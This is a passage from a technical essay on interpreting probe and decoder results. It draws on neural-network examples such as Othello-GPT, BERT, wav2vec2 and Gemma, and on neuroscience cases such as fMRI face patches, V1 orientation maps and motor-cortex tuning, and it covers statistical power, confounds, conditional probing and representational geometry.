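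Probes are sometimes trained on very little data. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used 100 prompts with 8,192 activations for each, and notes that a probe with these proportions will fit its training data perfectly whether or not there is any signal. It tested the probe on held-out prompts, penalised large weights, and reran the whole procedure 200 times with shuffled labels. These precautions protect against a false success, but they do much less to make a failure informative, because a real but weak signal could easily go undetected among so many activations.

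The same method can give different results on different inputs. In their survey of the linear representation hypothesis, Lee and colleagues note that simple vector arithmetic on GloVe, a set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger one. Someone who ran only the larger test might have concluded that the vectors contain few linear relations between words.

### Faces that fMRI missed

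Neuroscientists can sometimes check a failed decoder against recordings from individual neurons. Dubois, de Berker and Tsao (2015) did this in *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System Reveal Limitations of fMRI* for the face patches, a set of areas that macaques use to recognise faces. They could decode the viewpoint of a face from fMRI activity in every patch, but not whose face it was, although neurons in the anterior patches carried identity information very strongly. In a patch called AL, the neurons encode both viewpoint and identity, but they could decode only viewpoint from the patch's fMRI activity.

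Dubois and colleagues attribute the failure to weak clustering, meaning that neighbouring neurons don't tend to prefer the same person. A voxel's signal averages over its neurons, so a preference shows up clearly only if many of them share it. If N neurons have independent preferences, their average preference is about 1/√N as strong as a typical neuron's. For the 40,000 or so neurons in a three-millimetre voxel, that is about 1/200.

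In humans, early decoding studies found no sign of identity in the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces, but later studies did. In *Successful Decoding of Famous Faces in the Fusiform Face Area*, Axelrod and Yovel (2015) showed participants eight photographs of each of two Israeli politicians and could tell from activity in the right fusiform face area which man a participant was viewing. In a replication with five participants and two actors, accuracy was about 60%, against 50% for guessing. The original result was significant when the analysis used 20 or more voxels from the area, but not when it used only the 10 most active.

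Axelrod and Yovel found no identity information in a face-selective area of the anterior temporal lobe, even though the area that may correspond to it in monkeys clearly represents identity. They leave open whether the area lacks the information, the signal was too weak or the analysis wasn't sensitive enough. Their decoder couldn't distinguish two types of cup there either, so there was no evidence that it could decode anything from that area. It also failed to distinguish the two politicians in the amygdala and the prefrontal cortex, and they suggest that the two may have been too alike in age and occupation.

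### Cells tuned to a self-centred view

The choice of coordinates made cells in the lateral entorhinal cortex, which supplies much of the input to the hippocampus, look only weakly spatial. Researchers had plotted the cells' activity against the animal's location in the room, but Wang and colleagues (2018) found that the cells encode space from the animal's own perspective, unlike the world-centred place cells and grid cells (Kavli JHU, *Lateral Entorhinal Cortex encodes an egocentric perspective of objects in the environment*).

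A simple model shows how room coordinates can hide such a code. Let φ be the direction from the animal to an object, measured in the room, and let θ be the direction the animal is facing. A cell that responds to the object's direction relative to the animal has the response

r = g(φ − θ)

At any one location, φ is fixed. If the animal faces every direction equally often there, the cell's average response is the average of g over all angles. This average is the same at every location, so a map of average activity in the room would be flat, even for a cell with perfectly precise tuning. Real animals don't face every direction equally often in every place, which would leave a faint pattern in the map. The same thing happened with disc colour in Othello-GPT, which the network encoded clearly, but the probe used the wrong frame of reference.

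### Better syntax from a different distance

Work on grammar shows that a probe can also fail to find a mapping that it is able to express. In a dependency tree, each word is linked to the word it depends on, and the distance between two words is the number of links between them. Hewitt and Manning's structural probe looks for a matrix B that makes the distance

d(hᵢ, hⱼ) = ‖Bhᵢ − Bhⱼ‖

as close as possible to the distance in the tree. An algorithm then builds a tree by linking words that are close together.

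White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, replaced this distance with one based on a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, without adding any parameters:

d² = 2 − 2 exp(−‖Bhᵢ − Bhⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

White and colleagues compared linear and RBF probes on activations from multilingual BERT. The RBF probe recovered a larger share of syntactic links in all six languages they tested, with increases from 58.0% to 62.8% in English and from 48.5% to 57.0% in Tamil. Two other nonlinear kernels did not help consistently. They conclude that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic knowledge nonlinearly. Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, also found the RBF probe more effective than the linear one on BERT.

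The RBF probe's higher score must come from training having found a better matrix B. For the same B, the RBF distance increases whenever the linear distance does, so both probes rank all pairs of words in the same order. The tree-building algorithm depends only on this order, so a linear probe using the RBF probe's matrix would have recovered just as many links. White and colleagues note that the RBF distance has a ceiling, which makes the probe concentrate on words that are close together in the tree, and these pairs determine the links. The linear probe's lower score is therefore evidence about its training objective, and a researcher who suspects that a class of mappings is too narrow should also try other objectives.

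### Scores in the middle

Suppose a probe for a yes-or-no variable scores 80%, where guessing would score 50%. If the score is still rising as the training set grows, the probe may just need more data. If the score has levelled off, the pattern of errors can help explain why.

The probe may be reading a variable that is correlated with the one it was trained to predict. If colour matches ripeness in 80% of apples, a probe that reads only colour will score 80% on ripeness, and all its errors will be on apples whose colour is misleading. The probes in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* may have done this. On one model, with labels from AI judges, they predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.84. Ten visible features of the answers, including length and completeness, predicted it with an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.97, because the models mostly failed by writing fragments. The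 probes could have got their scores from a rough record of the same features. The activations may contain more information about correctness, but the probes' scores are not evidence that they do.

A probe may also partly succeed because it can decode only one part of a compound variable. In Othello-GPT, for example, a linear probe scored 75% because it distinguished empty squares from occupied ones but could not identify the colour of a disc. An overall score doesn't show which parts the probe decoded, so researchers should also report accuracy for each part.

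The network's own state may also be wrong on some inputs. If the state matches the truth on a fraction a of them, and the probe reads the state correctly a fraction r of the time whether or not it is true, then the probe's score against the true labels is

ar + (1 − a)(1 − r)

A probe that reads a network's state perfectly scores 80% if that state is right 80% of the time. A probe that reads the state with 87.5% accuracy also scores 80% if the state is right 90% of the time. Comparing the probe's mistakes with the network's can help to distinguish these cases. Williams and colleagues made a similar comparison using people's judgements of shapes. Researchers can also test only inputs that the network answers correctly, but their conclusion then applies only to those inputs.

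Measurement noise can also explain a probe's errors in brain imaging, but not in a neural network, whose activations researchers can read exactly. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026), a study of the language model Gemma-4-31B, reports that activations recorded a second time for 20 inputs were identical to the last bit. Other variables that change from one input to the next can disturb a probe much as noise would, but their effect is a fixed function of the input, so a better probe or more training data could in principle remove it. The labels can still be noisy, for example when they come from people who disagree.

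### The path not chosen

Sion wanted to know whether a language model that chooses between two paths has information about the rejected one in its activations just before it answers. Each prompt described a small graph with two possible first moves, the links that followed and the rewards at the ends, and the model had to answer A or B. Sion first checked that candidate models could do the task, because a failed probe would be hard to interpret if the model couldn't follow the graph. Qwen3-4B chose correctly in only 9 of 16 two-step problems and was ruled out. Gemma got all 60 right.

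The first probe had to identify the second state on the rejected path from six candidates. It succeeded only if it was right on both graphs in a related pair, which random guessing would achieve 2.8% of the time. The probe succeeded on 2.0% of 293 pairs. A baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's choice, but no activations, succeeded on 19.5%.

This result is not strong evidence of absence, because the probe also could not reliably identify states on the chosen path, even when the prompt named them explicitly. Ordinary linear probes read the model's choice with 97% to 100% accuracy. The probe failed because it represented the candidates as fixed embeddings of their labels, taken out of context. When Sion instead used the activations from the places where the model read each label, success on pairs rose to about 69%. This didn't show presence either, because only two states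 existed at that depth, and a control that identified the chosen state and then named the other one reached 82%.

For the next experiment, Sion wrote pairs of prompts in which two states on the rejected path swapped roles, so that a different one led to the reward. The model's choice and the activations for both labels stayed the same. A decoder that used only those activations would have to give the same answer to both prompts, so its accuracy could not exceed 50%. The new probe also had access to the activations just before the answer, and it scored 47.9%. This time Sion included a positive control, in which the probe had to identify the first state on the chosen path from twelve candidates. It scored 39.9% on this control, well short of the 80% that Sion had required in advance, so the result was inconclusive.

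Sion had chosen layer 56 for the probe by its score on the target, but the target scores at all layers were close to chance. At layer 40, the positive control reached 75.2% and was still improving with more data. After Sion added 3,000 prompts and used the control to choose the layer, the control reached 88.6% on new graphs. The probe was also 75.6% accurate at identifying which state continued the chosen path. For the rejected path, it was 52.1% accurate, which was not significantly better than guessing (p = 0.18).

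Sion describes this result as exploratory and says only that the probe did not detect the rejected path. This caution seems right, because the same kind of probe scored 70.3% in prompts where the distinguishing lines came earlier and the labels' activations could therefore differ too.

### Planted signals

A positive control can also be artificial. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) tested whether a probe could read a model's final answer to multiple-choice questions from its activations at one layer and position. To check the probe, the researchers planted a known code for one of the four options. Their first probe, which represented the options by their text, failed this check, so they recorded the attempt as uninformative. A second probe, which used four fixed codes, recovered the planted option every time at full strength and 88.2% of the time at a tenth of that strength.

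They ran the probe on the natural activations only after that. It scored 26.6%, compared with 25% for guessing and 27.6% for always choosing the most common option. They had planned to call this outcome "No Early Belief" but changed the label to "Not Detected". The planted code was in the format the probe was built to read, and the network might use a different one. A natural control like Sion's avoids that problem, but it tests a different variable, which may be easier to read than the target, so using both controls would be better than using either alone.

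Some controls test a whole experiment. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) asks whether language models can report interventions on their own activations. If the experiment finds no correct reports, the intervention may have left no trace, or the scoring may have missed a correct report. The experimenters used linear probes to find places where the intervention left a readable trace, and excluded the others from the main analysis. They also tested a model they had trained to report such interventions, to confirm that their scoring would detect correct reports.

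### The smallest effect a test can detect

Even a well-designed probe can fail because the test set is too small. Suppose that it has 400 independent items, half of them "yes" and half "no". A guessing probe scores 50% on average, with a standard error of √(0.25/400), or 2.5 percentage points. To pass a one-sided test at the 5% level, the probe has to score 1.645 standard errors above 50%, which is 54.1%. A probe whose true accuracy is exactly 54.1% would pass only about half the time. For an 80% chance of passing, its true accuracy has to be another 0.842 standard errors higher:

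(1.645 + 0.842) × 2.5 ≈ 6.2 points

So a failure on this test is reasonable evidence against accuracies above about 56%, but not against an accuracy of 52%, which the test would miss about four times in five. Detecting an accuracy of 52% with 80% power would take about 3,900 items. With 100 balanced items, the test could reliably detect only effects of about 12 points or more.

*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives a similar formula for comparing two systems on the same n items, with the 0.25 replaced by the share of items that exactly one system gets right. If only one of a probe and a text baseline is right on 10% of 400 items, the smallest reliably detectable difference, again for a one-sided test, is about 3.9 points. Comparing a probe with a good baseline can therefore detect smaller differences than comparing it with chance.

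These formulas assume independent items, and their results can be badly wrong when items are dependent, as in Sion's data. The two prompts in each pair had opposite right answers. Sion at first planned to compare the share of pairs in which the probe got both prompts right with 25%. But a probe that has no information about the right answer and always gives opposite answers to the two prompts will get both right in half the pairs. In simulations of such a probe, the planned test gave a false positive every time. Before collecting the data, Sion replaced it with a test based on accuracy for single prompts, averaged over groups of related graphs.

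Sion also estimated that a confirmatory test on 600 new groups would have had only about a 35% chance of detecting a true advantage of two points, and decided not to run it. With a false-positive rate of 2.5%, the test would have been only 1.5 times as likely to fail if the information was absent as if the true advantage was two points.

### What a claim of absence should state

To defend a claim that a variable is absent, a researcher needs an upper bound on the score for a named class of probes and a positive control, and must specify the labels, the layer and position, the inputs and the amount of training data. If a linear probe scores 51% on the 400 items above, the one-sided 95% upper limit is about 55%. The researcher could then report that linear probes trained in this way read the variable from this layer with at most about 55% accuracy, while the same procedure recovered a comparable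 variable with 89% accuracy. Strictly, the limit applies only to the probe that was trained. Extending it to linear probes in general requires evidence that more data or a different training objective would not raise the score.

Whether 55% is low enough to count as absence depends on the purpose, so the researcher should decide beforehand what size of effect would matter. An equivalence test then checks whether the upper limit of the confidence interval falls below that size. A non-significant result alone doesn't establish that, and *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* says that its result is not an equivalence test. For Sion's final probe, the reported 95% interval runs from 48.0% to 55.7%, which is compatible with a small effect but makes a large one unlikely. Because this conclusion covers only that kind of probe on those prompts, it can remain true after someone finds a better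 probe.

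## Telling the target variable from variables correlated with it

A probe for grammatical category may do well just by recognising words, because many English words almost always belong to one category. A probe that can tell "table" from "eat" can often name the category without any information about how the sentence uses the word. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, use this example to illustrate a general weakness of decoding. Hewitt and Liang's control task doesn't remove the problem, because it measures how well a probe memorises arbitrary labels, and the link between a word and its category isn't arbitrary.

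Probes for sentence structure can use a similar shortcut, because words that depend on each other tend to be close together. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained structural probes on ordinary sentences and tested them on generated ones such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", where the adverbs separate the subject and verb without changing the link between them. Accuracy on this link had already fallen by about 40 percentage points at a distance of three words. The probes still found links far more accurately than baselines that used word order or the unprocessed activations, so they weren't relying on closeness alone. But a single score on ordinary text would not have shown how much they depended on it.

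In brain imaging, the correlated variable can be the experimental protocol. *How machine learning is shaping cognitive neuroimaging* (Varoquaux and Thirion, 2014) discusses a decoder that Poldrack and colleagues trained on eight studies to predict which of 22 mental concepts a new person's brain images involved. The training and test images came from the same protocols, so the decoder may have detected the protocols instead of the concepts.

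### Fine columns or a coarse map

Neuroscientists have argued for two decades about which signal Kamitani and Tong's orientation decoder used. Kamitani and Tong attributed its performance to orientation columns and supported this explanation with a simulation, in which perfectly regular columns gave poor decoding and slightly irregular ones gave results much like the real data. The simulation shows only that columns could have produced the result.

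The main rival explanation relies on the fact that the primary visual cortex (V1) forms a map of the visual field. If each part of the map responds a little more to radial orientations (those that point towards the centre of gaze), a vertical grating will produce more activity in the parts that represent the areas above and below the centre, and a horizontal grating in the parts that represent the left and right. A decoder could then infer the orientation from where V1 is most active, without using any signal from columns.

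Kamitani and Tong had tested for this by dividing the voxels into 16 sections by their angle around the centre of gaze and equalising the average response of the sections on every trial. The decoder's typical error rose only from 22.7 to 26.7 degrees, so they attributed most of the information to local variation. However, this control removes only what the voxels in a section have in common. If some of them follow the radial bias more strongly than others, the differences between them will still change with orientation.

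Freeman, Brouwer and colleagues (2011), in *Orientation Decoding Depends on Maps, Not Columns*, measured the bias in each voxel. Three people watched a grating turn through 16 orientations every 24 seconds. Each voxel's preferred orientation changed smoothly across V1 and had a correlation of 0.52 with the angular position the voxel represented. Freeman and colleagues then removed the part of each voxel's signal that its angular position predicted, which made the decoder less accurate. To check that the loss came from removing the map in particular, they also removed components that they had assigned to the voxels at random.

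Some accuracy in decoding orientation remained after Freeman and colleagues removed the angular-position map. To test whether this remainder had to come from columns, they decoded angular position itself, adding noise until the initial accuracy matched that for orientation. Removing the map then left about as much accuracy as it had for orientation, so imperfect removal could explain the whole remainder. They also averaged voxels with similar angular positions, which destroys fine patterns but keeps the coarse map, and concluded that the map was necessary and sufficient for decoding orientation.

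Alink, Krugliak and colleagues (2013), in *fMRI orientation decoding in V1 does not require global maps*, disputed the claim that decoding depends on such maps. A useful stimulus for this question is a pair of logarithmic spirals tilted everywhere 45 degrees to opposite sides of the radial direction, because a purely radial preference favours neither spiral. *Local opposite orientation preferences in V1* reports that voxels with opposite preferences are intermingled, and that each group can support decoding on its own. A smooth radial map would not produce such a mixture.

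The coarse map may be partly a product of the stimulus. Experimenters usually show gratings through a ring-shaped window, and neurons whose receptive fields straddle its edge respond to both the stripes and the change in contrast. Roth, Heeger and Merriam (2018), in *Stimulus vignetting and orientation selectivity in human visual cortex*, simulated V1 and summed the responses of all orientation channels at each location, which should have cancelled any orientation preference. The simulated voxels still responded most strongly to radial orientations. The model also predicted that a different pattern of contrast would rotate these preferences by 90 degrees, and brain scans confirmed it.

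Roth and colleagues trained a decoder with one contrast pattern and tested it with the other, and it scored below chance. When they shifted the labels by 90 degrees, its accuracy returned almost to the level it had reached within a single pattern. A decoder with no information would have scored at chance both times, so this one was using a systematic signal that depended on the contrast pattern as well as the stripes. The answers from Nanda's colour probe for Othello-GPT reversed between black's turns and white's, which similarly showed that its signal depended on whose turn it was as well as on colour.

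Freeman and colleagues tried to rule out an edge effect by blurring the edges of the ring over five degrees of visual angle, and the correlation with angular position persisted at 0.36. But in the model of Roth and colleagues, any change in contrast produces the effect, however gradual, so this control could not rule out an edge effect.

Later evidence makes a single explanation unlikely. *Natural scene sampling reveals reliable coarse-scale orientation tuning in human V1* finds a radial bias that the window cannot explain, and suggests that fine and coarse codes for orientation coexist. The signal that decoders use can also depend on the task. In *Visual working memories are abstractions of percepts*, changing the contrast pattern affected orientation decoding while people looked at gratings but not while they remembered them. The original finding that V1 activity predicts orientation still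 holds, but the inference that fMRI was detecting columns is less secure, because a coarse bias accounts for much of the decoding and accuracy alone cannot distinguish that bias from a columnar signal.

### Why probe weights do not locate the information

Kamitani and Tong also argued against a global bias by colouring each voxel by the orientation for which it had the largest decoder weight, which produced a scattered map. Freeman and colleagues found a smooth map, but they derived it from each voxel's own responses. A voxel's weights and responses can differ greatly, so a scattered map of weights is weak evidence against a smooth map of orientation preferences.

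The two activations used earlier to separate a probe's weights from the direction of change also show why. They are x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n, where s is the target variable. The best readout of s is x₁ − x₂, which gives x₂ as large a weight as x₁ even though x₂ by itself carries no information about s.

The effect persists even when the cancellation is imperfect. If s has variance 1, n has variance 10, and independent noise with variance 1 is added to x₂, the least-squares weights are 11/21 for x₁ and −10/21 for x₂. Alone, x₁ explains 9% of the variance in s and x₂ explains none, but together they explain 52%. Someone who ranked the activations by the size of their weights would consider them almost equally informative.

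A voxel that carries the signal can also get too small a weight. Kriegeskorte and Douglas note that when two voxels carry the same signal, a fitting method that favours few nonzero weights may pick one and ignore the other. Varoquaux and Thirion add that brain-imaging studies usually have so few samples relative to voxels that many different weight maps predict about equally well.

A simple correction is to multiply the weights w by the covariance matrix Σ of the activations:

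Σw = cov(x, wᵀx)

This gives the covariance of each activation with the probe's output. In the noisy example the result is (1, 0), which correctly shows that only x₁ varies with s. But if another activation contains only a variable correlated with s, the corrected map will include that activation too. Kriegeskorte and Douglas suggest comparing the accuracy of decoders fitted separately to each region instead of interpreting the weights.

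### Movement direction or muscle activity

Research on the motor cortex shows how a confounded variable can produce exactly the pattern that a hypothesis predicts. In experiments that *Vectorial principles of sensorimotor decoding* describes, a monkey moved a handle from a central light to one of eight lights around it. About 75% of the motor-cortex cells active during the movements changed their firing rate in an orderly way with direction. *Functional architecture of M1 cells encoding movement direction* gives the standard formula for a cell's rate:

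f(θ) = b + k cos(θ − θ_PD)

Here θ is the direction of movement, θ_PD is the cell's preferred direction, b is its average firing rate and k is the size of the change in rate around that average. Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues decoded the movement with a population vector, which sums the cells' preferred directions and gives more active cells more weight. It predicts direction well, and researchers have used it to control robotic arms and cursors. Georgopoulos took direction to be a fundamental variable in controlling the arm.

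Cells that control muscles would look much the same. Suppose that muscle j pulls the hand in direction θⱼ, and that its activity varies around a resting level in proportion to cos(θ − θⱼ). A cell that drives several muscles with strengths aⱼ then varies as

Σⱼ aⱼ cos(θ − θⱼ) = A cos(θ − φ)

because cosines with the same period always add up to another cosine. The cell has a preferred direction φ even though it controls only muscles. If these preferred directions are spread evenly, a population vector will point in the direction of movement. Real muscles can pull but not push, so the formula is only approximate, but it shows that neither cosine tuning nor a successful population vector can decide the question. Emanuel Todorov made a fuller argument of this kind in 2000 with a model in which motor cortex activates muscles directly, and proponents of directional coding disputed it.

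The anatomy suggests that motor cortex has some role in muscle control. According to *From Parametric Representation to Dynamical System*, motor cortex sends fibres to the spinal cord, and the number that connect directly to the neurons driving the muscles increases from monkeys to apes to humans. Teka, Hamade and colleagues (2017), in *From the motor cortex to the movement and back again*, modelled the whole pathway from motor cortex to six arm muscles to study how cortical activity correlates with movement. They assume that such correlations should exist in any case, because accurate movements need precise muscle activity.

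The best evidence for direction comes from a task without movement. *Motor directional tuning across brain areas* describes monkeys that pushed on a fixed handle in directions shown on a display while a steady load pulled in various other directions. Single-cell activity followed the direction of the net force. This is hard to reconcile with a simple muscle code, since the muscles also had to counteract the load. But the net force pointed in the direction shown on the display, so the experiment did not separate the force from the instruction.

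*A Review of Control Strategies in Closed-Loop Neuroprosthetic Systems* (2016) still treated whether motor cortex represents muscles or movement as an open question. *Biomechanics and neural control of movement, 20 years later* says that each neuron reflects several movement variables at once, which makes it doubtful that any single label is right. The question matters a great deal for a theory of what motor cortex does, but it hardly matters for a prosthetic arm as long as the decoder predicts the intended movement.

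### Conditional probing

When researchers can name and measure the correlated variable, they can ask what the activations add to it. John Hewitt and colleagues proposed a method for this in 2021, called conditional probing, which extends the definition of usable information. Let T be the target, R the activations and C the variable to control for. Then

I_V(R → T | C) = H_V(T | C) − H_V(T | C, R)

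The first term is the lowest cross-entropy a permitted probe can reach with C alone, and the second is the lowest a permitted probe can reach with both C and the activations. If the target variable is grammatical category, C would be the identity of the word.

Suppose a text contains only nouns and verbs, in equal numbers. Half of the word occurrences are unambiguous, and the other half are words like "walk" that are nouns half the time. A probe that uses only the word's identity correctly classifies all of the unambiguous cases and half of the ambiguous ones, for an accuracy of 75%. The category has one bit of entropy, and the word supplies half a bit of information about it on average. The table compares three sets of activations, assuming that the probe is flexible enough to use any information they contain.

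| Content of the activations | Information from activations alone | Gain over word identity alone | Conditional information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word identity only | 0.5 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Category of ambiguous words only | 0.5 bits | 0 | 0.5 bits |
| Both | 1 bit | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits |

Subtracting one score from the other treats the first two cases alike, even though only the second has activations that contain information about how the sentence uses the word. Conditioning distinguishes them because it gives the probe the word's identity directly, so the probe doesn't have to extract it from the activations.

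The result depends on how well C captures the confound. If C records the word imprecisely, the activations can improve the prediction just by identifying the word better. The permitted probes must also be able to combine C with the activations. A linear probe, for example, would miss a category that depends on their product.

### Reconstructing activations from several variables

Conditional probing tests one target at a time, and its scores, like ordinary decoding scores, can't be compared directly across targets. In Shen and colleagues' experiments on wav2vec2, a network that processes recorded speech, linear probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the phone (the individual speech sound) with 70.3%. Both accuracies are averaged over classes and come from the best layer for each target. The two targets differ in how many classes they have and how hard those classes are to tell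 apart, so these figures don't show whether speaker or phone has more influence on the activations.

Shen and colleagues use an encoding probe, which predicts the activations from all the variables together. For speech, the variables describe the sound, the phones, the speaker, the words and the syntax. The probe is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, and its score is the unexplained variance on held-out data:

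UV = SS_res / SS_tot = 1 − R²

SS_res is the sum of squared prediction errors and SS_tot is the total variation of the activations around their average. To measure the contribution of a set of features F, Shen and colleagues remove it, fit the probe again and calculate

contribution of F = UV(all features except F) − UV(all features)

Since every contribution is a share of the same total variance, they can compare speaker and phone directly.

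The comparison reversed the ranking implied by the decoding scores. In the original wav2vec2, removing the phonetic or acoustic features increased the unexplained variance more than removing the speaker labels did. The order was the same in a version tuned for speech recognition, where the speaker labels contributed even less. In a version tuned to identify speakers, all the features together explained most of the variance in the top four layers, but almost none without the speaker labels. The phonetic features barely contributed, although a probe could still decode phones from those layers better than the baseline.

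The last result may be specific to the recordings, because Shen and colleagues tuned that network on the same 100-hour collection of speech that they used for the probe. Another speaker-identification network, tuned on different data, gave results much like those of the original wav2vec2. Shen and colleagues mention the difference in data as one possible reason the two tuned networks differed.

In their second case study, Shen and colleagues found that removing either the word features or the syntactic features increased the unexplained variance in BERT and in two versions of wav2vec2, though removing the word features increased it more. They conclude that these networks encode syntax beyond what the words explain.

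There are two reasons to be cautious about this. First, the syntactic features include word position and sentence length, and BERT receives positions as input, so some of their contribution may have little to do with grammar. Second, the word features capture word identity imperfectly. They consist of 100 numbers per word, from which a linear classifier could predict the part of speech only 62.8% of the time, so the part-of-speech labels may have added information about the words that those numbers lacked. A fairer test would separate position from the other syntactic features and give each common word its own label.

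The size of a feature set also affects its contribution. Compressing the word features from 100 numbers to 25 reduced their contribution to about 57% of the original, and compressing them to 10 reduced it to 29%. Shen and colleagues therefore trust comparisons of the same features across networks more than comparisons between features.

### Transfer to new cases and to correlated properties

Another way to identify what a probe detects is to test it where the target and the correlated variables would lead to different results. A probe for grammaticality should work on kinds of error that were not in its training data, and its output should not depend on whether a sentence is plausible or true. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, ran both tests on 25 language models with between 14 million and 14 billion parameters.

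They used a mass-mean probe, whose weights are the difference between the average activations for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences:

θ = μ₁ − μ₀

The probe classifies a sentence as grammatical if θᵀx is positive, where x is the sentence's activations after centring. Unlike least squares, this method does not give an activation weight just because it cancels noise. In the example with x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n, the averages for high and low values of s would differ only in x₁. However, the probe is less accurate.

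Li and Kim fitted a probe to each of 40 sets of sentence pairs, which covered errors such as wrong verb agreement, and tested it on all 40. They counted a test as a success if the probe beat probes trained on shuffled labels by a significant margin of at least five points. On average, 55.9% of the tests succeeded. Leaving out tests on the kind of error the probe was trained on lowered the rate by about two points. The rate ranged from 8% in the smallest model to 94% in Llama-3.1-8B. Probes that read the activations just before the error appeared failed, as expected, because the sentences in a pair are equally grammatical up to that point.

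When Li and Kim applied grammaticality probes to 26 datasets about other properties, such as plausibility, truth and how easily a reader can picture the sentence, only 11.2% of the tests succeeded. Probes trained on those properties transferred to grammaticality 11.5% of the time. The probes are therefore fairly but not perfectly selective.

Probability is the most serious confound, because language models usually give grammatical sentences higher probability. Li and Kim trained probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, reversing the usual correlation. A probe that relied on probability should then have failed on ordinary test sentences, but the largest drop in any model's average accuracy was 3.2 points. Plausibility also made little difference, as probes trained on plausible sentences lost about one point on average when every test sentence, grammatical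 or not, was implausible.

They also removed the direction φ of a correlated property from the probe:

θ′ = θ − (θ·φ / ‖φ‖²) φ

After this change, moving the activations along φ no longer affects the probe's output. Removing directions for plausibility and similar properties hardly changed the results, while removing the average direction computed from other grammaticality datasets made the probes useless. The second result shows that the procedure could have removed a shared signal in the first case if there had been one.

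These results are good evidence that the larger models have a direction related to grammaticality in general. But the direction doesn't separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences very well. Even in the five models with the strongest signals, accuracy on English averaged 66.6%. Probes trained on English transferred to some extent to five other languages. Performance dropped little in the Llama models but a lot in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B.

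### Shared and omitted variables

No statistical control can divide up variance that two variables explain equally well. Suppose that a target variable t and another variable c both have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and that an activation equals t + c. An encoding probe with both variables explains all of the activation's variance. A probe with only one of them still explains 95%, because each variable predicts most of the other. Removing either variable therefore lowers the explained variance by only 5 percentage points, which leaves 90% that could belong to either, even though both contribute equally. A small drop can mean that a variable has little effect on the activations or that a correlated variable still in the probe explains most of the same variance. Removing both shows how much they explain jointly but not how to divide it.

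More data from the same source makes these estimates more precise but does not reduce the shared part. That requires inputs on which the variables are less correlated, such as the two contrast patterns used for orientation.

Omitted variables are harder to deal with because they aren't in the analysis. If an unmeasured variable affects the activations and is correlated with part of speech, both conditional probing and the encoding probe can attribute its effect to part of speech. Transfer tests offer some protection, since an unknown confound may not be correlated with the target in new cases, but Li and Kim could test only for properties that already had datasets.

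All of these methods observe activations without changing them. Roth and colleagues did manipulate the stimulus, but this showed only what drives activity in V1, not how later areas use it. Shen and colleagues say that their encoding probe measures associations and cannot establish what role a variable plays in the network's computation.

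## Comparing whole hypotheses about a representation

Even a poor description of a network's activations can explain a statistically significant share of their variance. Suppose an activation equals a variable z, and a researcher's encoding probe contains a different variable whose correlation with z is 0.3. The probe explains 9% of the variance, and with 1,000 independent inputs this result is about ten standard errors from zero. Kriegeskorte and Douglas use the term "single-model-significance fallacy" for treating such a result as evidence for the model. They compare the result with a significant linear correlation, which shows that two variables are related but not that the relationship is linear.

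To learn more, a researcher has to score rival hypotheses on the same data. Each hypothesis should be complete, specifying which features the activations contain and how strong each one is. *Representational models* (Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte, 2017) treats each such hypothesis as a prediction about a single matrix.

### The second-moment matrix

Let U be a table of activations with one row for each of K inputs and one column for each of P units. A row is the pattern that one input produces, and a column is one unit's profile across the inputs. The second-moment matrix is

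G = UUᵀ / P

It has K rows and K columns. To get the entry for inputs i and k, multiply each unit's activation for i by its activation for k and average the products over the units. G doesn't record which unit does what, but it fixes the representational geometry, because the squared distance between two patterns, divided by the number of units, is

dᵢₖ = Gᵢᵢ − 2Gᵢₖ + Gₖₖ

G also determines how well a linear probe can read any feature. If f lists the feature's value for each input, and the noise is Gaussian and equally strong in every direction, the quality of the best linear readout from all units depends only on fᵀGf. If the readout has access to only some units, its quality also depends on whether the information is concentrated in a few units or spread over many, which G doesn't show.

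Disc colour in Othello-GPT is a small example. Owner and turn combine in four ways, labelled A to D. The player about to move owns the disc in A and B, and the opponent owns it in C and D. Black is about to move in A and C, and white in B and D.

Across these positions, ownership is m = (1, 1, −1, −1), the turn is t = (1, −1, 1, −1), and colour is their product, c = (1, −1, −1, 1). If the activations contain ownership and turn with equal strength, then G = mmᵀ + ttᵀ, and

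cᵀGc = (cᵀm)² + (cᵀt)² = 0

G alone thus gives the same result for colour as before. No linear probe can read colour, but a nonlinear one can, because the squared distance between any two of the four patterns is at least 4.

### Three ways to test a predicted matrix

A hypothesis usually starts as a table of features, M, with one row per input and one column per feature. If the activations are weighted sums of these features, U = MW, then

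G = MΩMᵀ

where Ω = WWᵀ / P describes how large the weights are and how they vary together. Neuroscientists have three main methods for testing a predicted G.

Encoding analysis fits the weights with an encoding probe and scores it on held-out activations. Pattern component modelling (PCM) never estimates the weights. It treats each unit's profile as a random draw from a Gaussian distribution,

y ~ N(0, sG + σ²I)

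where s is the strength of the signal and σ² the variance of the noise, and it calculates how likely the observed profiles are under each hypothesis. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes the distance between the patterns for every pair of inputs and compares these distances with the predicted ones.

| Method | Input | Fitted quantities | Score | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
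| Encoding analysis | Features, and a penalty on large weights | A weight for each feature and unit, plus the strength of the penalty | Accuracy on held-out activations | Activations are weighted sums of the features, and the penalty suits the true weights |
| PCM | Predicted G | Signal strength and noise variance | Likelihood of the observed profiles | Signal and noise are Gaussian, and units are independent |
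| RSA | Predicted distances | At most an overall scale, if the hypothesis is fixed | Match between predicted and observed distances | A rank correlation needs only the right order of distances, a Pearson correlation a linear relationship |

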